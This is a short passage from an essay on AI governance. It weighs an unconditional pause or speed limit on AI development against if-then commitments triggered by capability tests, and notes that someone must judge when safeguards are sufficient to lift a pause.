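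A speed limit also slows the development of harmless models. People who expect the tests to improve soon have reason to prefer triggers, while those who expect models to outgrow the tests have reason to want the limit now. Unless an unconditional pause is permanent or ends on a fixed date, somebody has to decide when to lift it. That means judging which safeguards are sufficient and which models they make safe to build, as an if-then commitment also requires.
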